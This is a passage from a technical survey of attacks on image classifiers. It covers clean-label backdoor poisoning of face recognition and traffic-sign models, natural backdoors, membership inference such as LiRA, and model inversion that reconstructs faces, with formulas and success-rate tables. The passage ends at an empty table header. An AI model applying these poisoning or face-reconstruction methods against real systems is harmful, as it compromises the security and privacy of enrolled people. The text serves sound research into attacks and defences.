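A network is unlikely to learn the trigger from correctly labelled pictures, because it can predict the label from what the pictures already show. If the attacker puts the square on photographs of birds, for example, the network can rely on the wings and beaks. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that clean-label attacks with arbitrary triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 only when the attacker altered about 70% of the target class. At that level, the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures of that class fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a developer who compared the classes would probably notice.

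Earlier clean-label methods tried to get around this in two ways. Some distorted the birds or mixed in features of other classes, making them harder to recognise so that the network would rely on the trigger instead. Others subtly changed pictures of the target class so that the network would process them much like triggered pictures of another class. Both approaches work best with a model that can already tell the classes apart, so researchers gave the attacker training data from every class.

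That assumption is reasonable for someone who supplies a complete dataset, but not for someone enrolling in a face recognition system. Zeng and colleagues point out that developers often build face recognition datasets by combining photographs from many users. Each user controls their own pictures, can't easily alter anyone else's, and may not know who the other users are. An enrolling user therefore has data for only one class, but that data consists of actual training records, which most attackers can't expect to have.

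The example applies only to systems that train on the enrolment photographs, as a closed-set classifier does. Many identification systems just store an embedding of each new person, so altered photographs would not plant a backdoor in their networks. The backdoor also only makes the system recognise other people as the enrolled person when they show the trigger. An attacker could use it to share their own access with accomplices, but to pass as a colleague they would need to get altered pictures into the colleague's class.

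### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues asked whether an attacker with examples of only the target class could still plant a backdoor. Their answer was to stop using arbitrary triggers and compute one that already looks like the target class to a network. The attacker trains a surrogate on public images from the same general field, such as faces of unrelated people, and then briefly on the target class. With xᵢ for the attacker's examples, t for the target class and L for the surrogate f's loss, the trigger is the small pattern δ that minimises

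Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), t).

This pattern makes the surrogate classify pictures of birds as birds with even higher confidence. The attacker adds it to a few bird pictures, keeps their labels unchanged and submits them for training. After training, adding the same pattern to a picture of a truck should make the network classify it as a bird.

| Training data | Public images used by the attacker | Altered images | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
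|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 0.5% | 97.36% |
| PubFig, faces of 83 public figures | CelebA | 3 of 12,454 | About 2% of an average class | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | Caltech-256 | 50 of 100,000 | 10% | 85.81% |

The paper's headline figures, 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, are for the CIFAR-10 attack. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the attacker altered 10% of the target class in that experiment. None of the attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The earlier clean-label methods had data from every class, but with the same 25 images on CIFAR-10 they succeeded between 3% and 6% of the time.

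The network learns this trigger easily because the computed pattern points in a direction that the network would associate with birds anyway, whereas a coloured square is a new feature that has to compete with wings and beaks. Zeng and colleagues describe the pattern as pointing towards the inside of the class. That direction depends mostly on where the bird images lie, and much less on the boundaries between birds and each of the other classes.

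The formula for linear networks by Stevinson and colleagues helps explain why one class can be enough. The best perturbation from class j to class k depends on w_k − w_j, so an attacker who wants trucks to be classified as birds has to know about trucks. But a backdoor trigger has to work on pictures from every class, so it depends roughly on the average of w_k − w_j over all the other classes. That average compares birds with all the other classes combined, and a large collection of public images is a fair substitute for those classes.

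The results for different architectures support this account. Across nine combinations of three surrogate and three target architectures, the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded between 82.05% and 100% of the time, and using the same architecture for both did not always give the best results. In the face recognition attacks in *FACESEC*, by contrast, most attempts failed when the attacker didn't know the architecture. A poisoner has an advantage because the target network trains on the attacker's pattern, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a weakness the network already has.

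These experiments don't show that a handful of photographs is enough. The attacker altered very few images but seems to have computed the trigger from the complete target class, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,000 bird images. The public images also contributed a great deal. Without the brief training on birds, a surrogate trained on the public images still produced a trigger that worked 85.88% of the time.

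Zeng and colleagues also made the trigger three times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images, arguing that people inspect test images less carefully. The trigger could change pixels by at most 16/255 of the brightness range in the poisoned images, but by almost a fifth of the range at test time. A detector that looks for fine-grained artefacts caught all the poisoned images. A smoother trigger lowered the detection rate to 58.96%, but in that test the attacker altered 0.8% of the training set, 16 times as many images as before, and the attack succeeded 90.30% of the time.

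### Choosing which images to alter

An attacker who has images from only one class can also make an ordinary trigger more effective by choosing which images to put it on. In *Wicked Oddities*, Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network relies on a trigger most when the rest of the picture is hard to learn from, so a trigger should work better on a blurry, oddly angled picture of a bird than on a typical one.

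To find such pictures without data from the other classes, they ran the target class through a public network and measured how far each image lay from its nearest neighbours in the class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(g(x), g(xᵢ))),

where g(x) is the public network's vector for image x and the sum covers the k nearest neighbours. The attacker alters the images with the highest scores. In an alternative version, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target class together with unrelated outside images, then picks the target-class images with the highest loss.

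The table compares random selection with selection using a public network trained without labels. In each case the attacker altered 10% of the target class, and the victim trained a ResNet-18.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 45.01% | 91.68% | 5.80% | 10.91% |
| Faint cartoon picture over the image | 37.55% | 52.90% | 41.54% | 47.97% |
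| Faint stripes | 60.54% | 80.59% | 48.07% | 57.12% |

Selection helped far less with traffic signs than with CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of GTSRB to its many unequal classes and to the gap between road signs and the photographs used to train the public network. Another reason may be that the dataset is made up of tracks, so each frame has up to 29 near-copies from the same drive past the same sign. Nguyen and colleagues used k = 50, and with that many close neighbours an unusual sign may not look isolated. If the method does pick it, it will probably pick most of the track as well, so 150 selected images could show as few as five different signs.

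Poisoning more images hardly helped either. With random selection, the stripes succeeded 47.63% of the time when the attacker altered 5% of the class and 48.67% when the attacker altered 20%. Some of these successes may have had little to do with the backdoor, since strong stripes could push even a clean classifier towards a common class.

The alternative version, with outside images, was less reliable on signs. Against a VGG19 network, selection using a surrogate that kept the outside images in their original classes did worse than random selection for two of the three triggers. For the stripes, the success rate was 28.98%, compared with 33.90% for random selection.

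Nguyen and colleagues also attacked sign classes of different sizes, adding the stripes to 10% of the images in each. Their class sizes differ from those in GTSRB's standard release, so they may have used another version of the dataset.

| Images in the target class | Random selection | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

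Other signs were much harder to pass off as a rare sign than as a common one. Part of the reason must be that 10% of a rare class is only 15 or 30 images. But an attacker who supplies data for a rare class may not be able to add many more without drawing attention, so the disadvantage would apply in practice too.

For faces, the target was one of 50 public figures, an actor with 322 training photographs. Altering a fifth of these photographs, about 64, gave a success rate of 13.20% when they were chosen at random and 24.92% when they were deliberately selected. Altering half raised the rates to 29.31% and 62.09%. *Narcissus* achieved 99.89% with only three photographs from the same collection, so for faces the choice of trigger seems to matter much more than the choice of images.

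The two methods can work together. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the *Narcissus* attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 random images and got a success rate of 56.16%, compared with the original 97.36%. The rate was 89.65% with 25 hard images and 13.06% with 25 easy ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, random selection gave 90.40%, slightly better than in the original paper, while easy images gave 1.88%. A result based on 25 images evidently depends a good deal on which images are chosen. The low figures for easy images also suggest that the computed pattern has little effect by itself and that the network learns it from the poisoned pictures.

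### What the other classes would add

An earlier selection method, by Gao and colleagues, trains a surrogate on the victim's whole dataset, so comparing against it helps show how much an attacker loses by seeing only one class. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87.62% with the patch, 58.20% with the cartoon and 80.76% with the stripes, compared with 91.68%, 52.90% and 80.59% for selection with a public network. For choosing images, at least, the public network was about as useful as all the training data from the other nine classes.

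Nguyen and colleagues also varied how much of the target class the attacker could see. The attacker altered the same number of CIFAR-10 images each time but chose them from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000. The success rates with the stripes were 76.35%, 70.65% and 68.92%, respectively. Cutting the sample by four-fifths lowered success by about seven percentage points, and the attack still did better than random selection from the full class. But even the smallest sample had 1,000 images of a single class, which is more than most people could supply of their own face without arousing suspicion.

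### Too few images, too few classes or the wrong source

The assumption that the attacker's sample has the same distribution as the training data can fail in several ways, and Li and colleagues tested three of them separately. In these tests, the attacker could contribute only a few images, images from only some classes, or images of a different origin. Success fell in all three cases, but by very different amounts.

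They attribute this to what they call entanglement, meaning that a network learns the trigger together with whatever else is in the poisoned pictures. If the poisoned pictures come from every class, the trigger appears with the same mixture of objects in training as in later use. If the pictures all show frogs, the network partly learns "trigger and frog", so the trigger is less effective on a truck. If they all come from the target class, their natural features also compete with the trigger, because those features already predict the right label.

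The ranking in their CIFAR-10 experiments fits this explanation. For the same number of poisoned images, attacks succeeded most often when the images came from all classes, less often when they were mislabelled pictures from one other class, and least often when they were correctly labelled pictures from the target class. The clearest figures come from a small set of aerial photographs in 21 classes, where the attacker poisoned and relabelled 5% of the 1,050 training images.

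| Trigger | Poisoned images from all classes | Poisoned images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| Faint picture over the image | 79.8% | 32.9% |
| Pattern computed to resemble the target class | 86.0% | 72.2% |
| Pattern computed to stand out from any image | 89.8% | 58.5% |

Restricting the attacker to one class lowered the attack's success rate by 14 to 47 percentage points, even though the attacker had just as many images and they still came from the right source. The drop was largest when the trigger was the faint picture. Li and colleagues suggest that the faint picture has more in common with ordinary images than a patch does, which makes it harder for the network to separate from its surroundings. This can't be true in general, because the patch was the weakest trigger on GTSRB.

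In the most direct test of the same-distribution assumption, the attacker used ImageNet pictures, while the victim's other data and the test images came from CIFAR-10. Despite having nothing from the victim's distribution, this attacker consistently did better than one with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from a single class. Li and colleagues present these results as graphs and conclude that the variety of the poisoned images matters as well as their origin.

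If the same holds for road signs, an attacker who can mislabel images would do better with phone photographs of many different signs than with perfectly matched crops of one. A clean-label attacker can't use this advantage, because every poisoned image has to belong to the target class.

The test of "too few images" is less informative about the attacker's sample because it varied how many images the attacker poisoned. An attacker may hold thousands of photographs but be able to submit only 20. *Wicked Oddities* kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied how many images the attacker could see, and the loss was modest. So the number of images an attacker can submit may limit them more than the number they can collect.

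Li and colleagues tried to make up for the missing data with CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. They used it to add faint noise that hides a picture's natural features, so that the network learns the trigger more easily. For clean-label attacks on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, this more than doubled the success rates of all four triggers they tried, but the rates had started so low that they were still poor. The attacker also needs the names of the victim's classes. Anyone can look these up for road signs, but a user enrolling in a face recognition system may not know them.

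A public model helps less when its training data is unlike the victim's. On the aerial photographs, when the attacker had only one class, noise from ordinary CLIP lowered the patch's success rate from 69.2% to 66.1%, while noise from a version of CLIP adapted to satellite images raised it to 83.7%. The attack still needs data similar to the victim's, but this can be data that someone else used to train the public model.

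### Planted triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a developer cannot pick out poisoned training images without further assumptions. Classical statistical methods for finding corrupted data assume that the clean data has a known shape, such as a bell curve, so that corrupted points stand out. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and without one a developer cannot distinguish a planted trigger from any other feature that goes with a label.

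They illustrate this by pasting hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, without changing any labels. A network trained on these pictures tends to classify other animals and objects as cats when they have a hat. But photographs of cats in hats are plausible, and a dataset could contain many by chance. A detection method that flags the hats would also have to flag any harmless detail that is common in one class.

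The attacker may not need to add any training examples. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and other researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the network's activations, and others that the trigger is small or that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is a network's average performance on images with some feature after training on exactly k other images that have it, the feature's strength is

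s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A successful trigger has to be strong in this sense, because the attacker needs a few images to have a large effect. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

A backdoor's trigger can be difficult to separate from the real features of a class. One of the defences tested in *Narcissus* repeatedly reconstructs likely triggers and trains the network to ignore them. Against this attack, it began to reconstruct recognisable features of the real classes before it had removed the backdoor, and the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell.

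Someone who holds only a few hundred images can notice that hats often appear on cats, but can't tell from the images how much a network will rely on the hats. To measure the strength of one such feature, a red square in CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset and compared networks whose halves contained different numbers of squares.

A rare trigger may not be detectable as a pattern in a small sample. In the *Narcissus* attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger controls the network's answer almost every time it appears, but only 25 of the 50,000 training images carry it. A random sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none of them. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature's usefulness averages over all images. Nearly all of them lack the trigger, so its usefulness for telling birds from everything else is only about 0.04. With 400 images,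 the standard error is about 0.05, so the trigger would be indistinguishable from chance correlations.

Those calculations assume that the sample comes from the training records themselves. Fresh images from the same distribution would not contain another attacker's trigger, because the trigger exists only in the altered files. Whether the attacker holds the training data or only similar data is therefore decisive here, although it made little difference to the face attacks in *FACESEC*.

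### Triggers in models trained on clean data

The tennis ball is an obvious case, but computed triggers for clean models seem to be common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models downloaded from the internet, none of them known to have been poisoned. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Each is a fixed way of altering inputs that makes the model give one particular wrong answer for most of them. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to the chosen class for 93.82% of the validation images.

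For most trigger types, 100 images were enough to construct a natural backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, and 300 were enough in an ImageNet model. Patches worked on 88.31% of images on average across 20 CIFAR-10 models, although this average uses the best of several target classes for each model. Triggers that slightly warp the image worked only 31.50% of the time. The highest figure, 99.95%, came from replacing half the picture with part of an image from another class, and it's debatable whether the model is wrong in that case.

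Tao and colleagues gave the attacker the model as well as the images, so most of their results are little help in judging what an attacker could do with the images alone. Their transfer test is more relevant to an attacker who lacks the target model. They used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, which changed the picture's general style, worked on about half the images for three of the networks, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers concluded that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset, which the networks had in common.

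This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer. It also suggests that an attacker could find a trigger in their own models and use it on the target without poisoning or querying it. But all eight networks, including the surrogates, had learned from the full CIFAR-10 training set, and the 100 images only helped to find the trigger. So the experiment doesn't show whether surrogates trained on a few hundred similar road signs would share the natural backdoors of a car maker's classifier.

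Researchers also use "natural backdoor" for something an attacker can find in a sample without any model. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched the public image collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects, such as jeans, that often appear beside many other objects. Such an object becomes a trigger only if somebody relabels the pictures that contain it, so the attacker would need control over labels. The search only involves counting which objects appear together, and a few hundred images would be enough to find the most common combinations.

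An attacker who can only look at data can therefore list candidate features, such as hats, antlers or a type of pole that often stands behind one kind of sign. Some of the most exploitable features may be missing from the list. A rare GTSRB class has only about seven different signs in the training set, so a classifier might learn something those seven share by coincidence, such as the same hedge in the background. Photographs of other signs of that class would not show the hedge, even if they matched the camera and cropping. The attacker also has to test each candidate on the target, or on a model trained on much the same data, to find out whether it works.

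## Experiments on learning about the training data

An attacker may want to learn about a model's training data without changing the model's answers. In face recognition, membership inference could reveal that someone's photograph is in a private dataset, and model inversion could show the face that goes with a name. Inverting a traffic sign classifier would be pointless because the appearance of traffic signs is already public.

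### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Models tend to be more confident about their training records than about new ones. But high confidence alone is weak evidence that a picture was in the training set, because almost any classifier can easily recognize a stop sign in a sharp, well-lit picture. The attacker therefore has to estimate how confident the target model would be about the same picture if it had not been trained on it.

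Shokri and colleagues introduced the usual method of membership inference in 2017, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). The attacker trains several "shadow models" on data from the same distribution as the target's. Because the attacker chose each shadow model's training records, they can observe how its outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

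The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, applies this idea to one record at a time. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, and notes each model's confidence p in the correct label. Most confidences lie very close to 1, so the attacker converts them to

φ = log(p / (1 − p)),

which spreads them out into something like a bell curve. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't. As *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes, they do this separately for every record. Finally, they query the target and compare how well the two distributions explain its value of φ:

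Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²).

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) presents this as a test between two hypotheses, "member" and "non-member". If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set.

Suppose φ averages 6 (a confidence of 99.8%) for shadow models trained with a photograph and 4 (98.2%) for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's φ is 6.5, then Λ is about 20, so this output is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the target's training set as if it was not. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only the models trained without the record and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

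The sample for this attack is usually large. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 models for each experiment, each on about half of the same dataset. They treated every model in turn as the target and used the others as its shadow models. The attacker therefore held all the target's training records, mixed with about as many others, and only had to identify which ones the target was trained on. An attacker with a few hundred similar images has much less to work with. A network trained on 500 signs would probably memorise them much more than one trained on tens of thousands, so its confidence would be a poor guide to the target's.

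### How often a positive result is right

The likelihood ratio doesn't account for how common members are among the candidates. If only 1% of the candidates were in the training set, the odds that any one photograph is a member start at 1 to 99. A ratio of 20 raises those odds to about 1 to 5, so the photograph is still probably not a member.

The same problem affects a test that sounds very accurate. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 were in the training set. The test catches 10% of the members and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 100 members and 99 non-members, and is right about half the time. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members, T the share of members caught and F the share of non-members wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

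πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same test would be right 99% of the time. Researchers have usually tested LiRA on balanced sets like this. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the threat, because the training set is normally a small part of the population an attacker would check.

Jebreel and colleagues also object that earlier evaluations often set the threshold using the target's scores on its own data, which requires knowing in advance which records are members. For CIFAR-10, each target had about 25,000 non-members, so the strictest setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, allowed a quarter of a false alarm, which in practice means none. Every record the test flagged was then a member, simply because the researchers had put the threshold above every non-member's score. To avoid this, Jebreel and colleagues used the median of the thresholds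 that worked for the shadow models.

Their third change was to attack better-trained models. In the table, "less overfitting" means they used more varied image transformations and stronger penalties on memorisation. "Pretrained" means they also started from a network trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of figures use a threshold set on the target and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The second of these columns follows from the formula above. The last column gives the average result at the stricter setting, with thresholds from the shadow models. Both columns of correct flags assume that 1% of candidates are members.

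| Target model | Members caught | Flags that are right | Flags that are right, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10.3% | 51% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 2.7% | 22% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and pretrained | 0.5% | 5% | 49% |
| GTSRB, ordinary training | 0.3% | 3% | 59% |
| GTSRB, less overfitting and pretrained | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |

LiRA can still identify some members of a badly overfitted model's training set with confidence. At the stricter setting, it identified 4% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's training members, and 95% of the images it flagged were members. It was much weaker against the better-trained models, which were also slightly more accurate on new images.

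The 59% average for traffic signs is less impressive than it looks because it depends on very few images. At the stricter setting, the attack caught 0.03% of the members, or about eight images per model. If it also flagged a single non-member, the share of correct flags at a 1% membership rate would fall from 100% to about 7%. The average therefore mostly combines models with no false alarms and models with one or two, and an attacker can't tell which kind they are attacking.

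Jebreel and colleagues attribute the weak results on signs to how well the classifier generalises. Its average loss was only 1.37 times as high on unseen images as on training images, compared with 71 times for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Another reason may be that GTSRB contains many frames of each physical sign. If the researchers divided the dataset image by image, a typical "unseen" frame had about 15 near-copies in the training set, so the classifier's output for it would be almost the same as for a training image. The attack could then fail on individual frames even if an attacker could use the model to find out which physical signs were in the training data. Identifying the signs would be enough for an attacker who wanted to know whether a developer's car had driven down a particular road.

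Random variation in training also affects which records the attack flags. Jebreel and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. The attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 of them, or 7.6%, in every run. Any two runs had about half of their flagged images in common. The ranking of images by risk varied much less, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. An attacker can therefore learn roughly what kind of record is exposed, but a single flag is weak evidence that a particular person's record was in the training set.

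### When the attacker's data lacks a class

All these results assume that the shadow models train on data from the same distribution as the target's. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) tested attacks without that match, using CINIC-10, which combines pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The target trained on the ImageNet pictures and the shadow models on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Each individual attack did significantly worse than with matching data, but combining several attacks recovered some of the loss.

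In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) trained a target model on half of the data and gave the attacker the other half with one class removed. The attacker had to identify which examples of the missing class the target was trained on. The setup was meant to reflect the position of auditors who want to check whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse but can't legally collect such images to build the test.

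Shadow models fail at this because they have to do the same task as the target, and a classifier trained without a class gives its label a probability near zero. The target gives the label a much higher probability, so every picture of the class looks like training data, including pictures the target was not trained on. The likelihood ratio then mostly reflects that the target was trained on the class.

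Thaker and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad categories as classes and leaving out one at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, LiRA identified an average of 1.4% of the members of the missing class, compared with 1% for random guessing. LiRA often did no better than a crude attack that uses one confidence threshold for all images.

Quantile regression did better. The attacker queries the target with images known not to be in its training data (non-members) and trains a network to predict, from the image alone, how high the target's score could plausibly be for a non-member. If a new image scores higher than predicted, the attacker flags it as a member. The network doesn't have to identify the class, so what it learns about easy and difficult images can carry over to unfamiliar ones. Thaker and colleagues used the gap between the target's two highest outputs as the score,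 so the attacker doesn't need the correct label either.

On CIFAR-100, quantile regression caught 3.8% of the members at the same false-alarm rate, 2.7 times as many as LiRA but still very few. If 1% of the candidates were members, fewer than 4% of those flagged would be members. In an ImageNet test, an attacker with images from only a tenth of the classes also caught 3.8% of the members, about half as many as with images from all the classes.

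A small random sample can have the same problem because it often leaves out rare classes. With traffic signs, the attacker can easily fix this by looking up the missing sign and photographing it.

### People the attacker does not know

An attacker's sample may contain none of the classes in a private face classifier. Suppose a company trains a closed-set classifier on its employees' photographs, and an outsider wants to know whether a certain person is among them. The outsider has one picture of that person and thousands of strangers' faces. Shadow models trained on the strangers' faces have no output for this person, and the outsider doesn't know which of the target model's outputs to compare with theirs.

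Quantile regression, at least, is still possible, because the outsider can query the classifier with strangers' faces and measure the gap between its two highest outputs. But a large gap for the person in question could mean either that the picture was in the training set or that the classifier was trained on other pictures of the same person. In both cases the outsider would have an answer about the person's employment, which makes this easier than ordinary membership inference. To find out whether the company used that exact photograph, the outsider would need other pictures of the person for comparison. Thaker and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well either attack would work, since their attacker still had 19 of the 20 CIFAR-100 classes.

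The employees enrolled in a verification or identification system need not be in the network's training data. If the company downloaded a network trained on celebrities, even a perfect membership inference attack would reveal only which celebrities' photographs were used to train it, and nothing about the employees.

### Reconstructing a face from a recogniser

Model inversion starts from a class label instead of a photograph. The obvious method is to adjust an image's pixels until the target model assigns a high confidence score to the chosen person. With a deep network, this usually produces meaningless patterns, because most images that score highly don't look like a face.

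The attacker can avoid this by searching only among realistic faces. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020), the attacker has the target's parameters and a collection of public face photographs. The attacker first trains a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a face. A second network, the discriminator D, is trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce faces that the discriminator classifies as real. Chen and colleagues also trained the discriminator to predict the scores that the target gives each public photograph. This encourages the generator to reproduce the facial details that the target uses.

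The second step is to search for values of z that produce the right person. If T_k(x) is the target's confidence that image x shows person k, the attacker minimises

−log D(G(z)) − λ log T_k(G(z)).

The first term penalises unrealistic faces, and the second penalises faces that the target doesn't recognise as person k. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues searched for a distribution of z instead of a single value, because many pictures can show the same person.

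The attacker gets general information about faces from the public photographs and information about the particular person's face from the target model, so they don't need a picture of that person or any knowledge of what the person looks like. Unlike a shadow model, the generator doesn't have to predict classes.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the target recognised only 0 to 4, and the attacker had only pictures of 5 to 9. When used to reconstruct a 0, an earlier inversion method tended to produce a 6, which the target accepted as a 0 because it had no class for 6. A separate classifier trained on all ten digits identified only 8% of that method's images as the intended digit, compared with 68% for Chen and colleagues' method. Similarly, a generator trained only on a narrow range of faces could produce the nearest face within that range, and the target might accept it.

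### "Public" faces from the same benchmark

Researchers measure success by training another network on the target's private photographs and counting how often it identifies the reconstructed face as the right person. By this measure, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 72% to 81% of the time against three classifiers that identify 1,000 people from CelebA. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

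The public photographs in that test were 30,000 other pictures from CelebA. None showed the 1,000 people, but all had the same source, alignment and cropping as the private ones. This kind of split is still common. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) divides three face collections by identity into a private and a "public" part, and adds a separate dataset as a harder test. With such a split, the attacker has no photographs of the people in the private data, but has photographs that match it almost perfectly in other respects.

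Chen and colleagues also tried the attack with public face images from other collections. With FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality portraits from the photo site Flickr, success against one CelebA classifier fell from 72% to 36%. With FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, it fell to 13%. They suggest FaceScrub did worse because its pictures are low-resolution and often show badly lit or partly hidden faces. Even 13% is far above chance for 1,000 people, but much of the attack's success had depended on the matched sample.

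In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that a better match can also be the worse choice. Their attacker sees only the name that the target assigns to each picture. The attacker generates faces until one gets the right name, then tries many small variations of its z and moves away from those that get a different name. When all the variations get the right name, the attacker tries larger ones, eventually reaching a face well inside the target's region for that person. Reconstructing one person took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries.

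| Private collection | Other people in the same collection | Success with those people's photographs | Success with FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9,177 | 75.67% | 46.00% |
| FaceScrub | 330 | 35.68% | 39.20% |
| PubFig83 | 33 | 66.00% | 80.00% |

For CelebA, which offered thousands of people from the same source, the matched faces worked much better. For PubFig83, a large collection from a different source worked better than 33 people from the same source. That difference is only seven of the 50 people attacked, but when Kahla and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method on the same data, its success rate also rose with the larger collection, from 62% to 88%. Kahla and colleagues conclude that a generator needs a large and varied set of faces to produce faces of people outside that set.

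So a small matching sample is of limited use for inverting a face classifier. From photographs of thirty-three people, a generator can learn how the private photographs are cropped and lit, but not how much human faces vary. An attacker can get that variety by downloading a free face generator trained on FFHQ. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, a standard method from 2022, the attacker uses such a generator unmodified. The sample might still help with details such as matching the crop, but none of these studies tested a large generator adapted with a few hundred matched photographs.

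The reported success rates may be too high. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) found that many of the faces counted as successes do not look like the person they are meant to show. The network that judges the results was trained on the same private photographs as the target model, so a pattern that fools one often fools the other, as happens when adversarial examples transfer between models.

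### Which features give a face away

Many defences against model inversion assume that a model leaks faces because it stores too much information about its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, challenged this assumption and proposed an alternative explanation based on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Their attacker had the target's parameters and a generator trained on FFHQ, which has no people in common with the private collections.

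They began with three tests of the storage explanation. In the first, they measured the statistical dependence between the training images and the networks' internal activations. Two of the most effective defences hardly changed it. When they adjusted another defence so that the dependence in the first layers fell sharply, the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.

In the second test, they shuffled the names on the training photographs, so the network could fit its training data only by memorising it. It reached 99.6% accuracy on that data, but the attack failed to reconstruct recognisable faces. This shows that a network can memorise its data without being vulnerable to this attack. The result is weaker evidence about memorisation in ordinary networks, because shuffling made each "person" a mixture of many people, so there was no single face to reconstruct.

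For the third test, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph. The network still identified 91.0% of test photographs correctly. The attack succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% against an undefended network of about the same accuracy trained on complete photographs. The reconstructions were complete faces, although the network had seen only scattered pixels, so the generator must have filled in much of the detail from its own training data. A developer therefore can't rely on withholding parts of an image from the model if those parts can be inferred from other people's faces.

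Torp and colleagues' explanation is that a model leaks faces when it relies on robust features and protects them when it relies on non-robust ones. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, are usually visible to people. If the model relies on that shape, the attacker can use the model's confidence to find the right nose. Non-robust features look like faint noise, and may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If the model relies on them, the attacker finds the right noise instead of the right face.

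If this is correct, defences that protect faces should also make models easier to fool with adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues found a close relationship between the two for defences meant to reduce stored information. The models' accuracy under attack by very small perturbations, together with their ordinary accuracy, explained about 93% of the variation in how many faces leaked, though ordinary accuracy contributed almost nothing. The fit is less remarkable than it sounds because it used four predictors for only 18 models. The relationship did not hold for defences that disrupt the attacker's search.

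A more direct test was to change the features on purpose. Torp and colleagues did this by reversing adversarial training. At each step, they took a photograph x of person y, computed a tiny perturbation δ that made the model see a different person y′, and trained the model to give that answer. The total loss was

L(x, y) + λ L(x + δ, y′),

where the first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary photographs. The second term resembles the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on slightly altered pictures with the wrong labels, and it rewards the same kind of feature. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly chose five for this treatment. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against the untreated networks and 6.5% against the treated ones.

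The table shows the main results for FaceScrub, with two attacks and three architectures.

| Architecture | Test accuracy, before and after | Standard attack, before and after | Stronger attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
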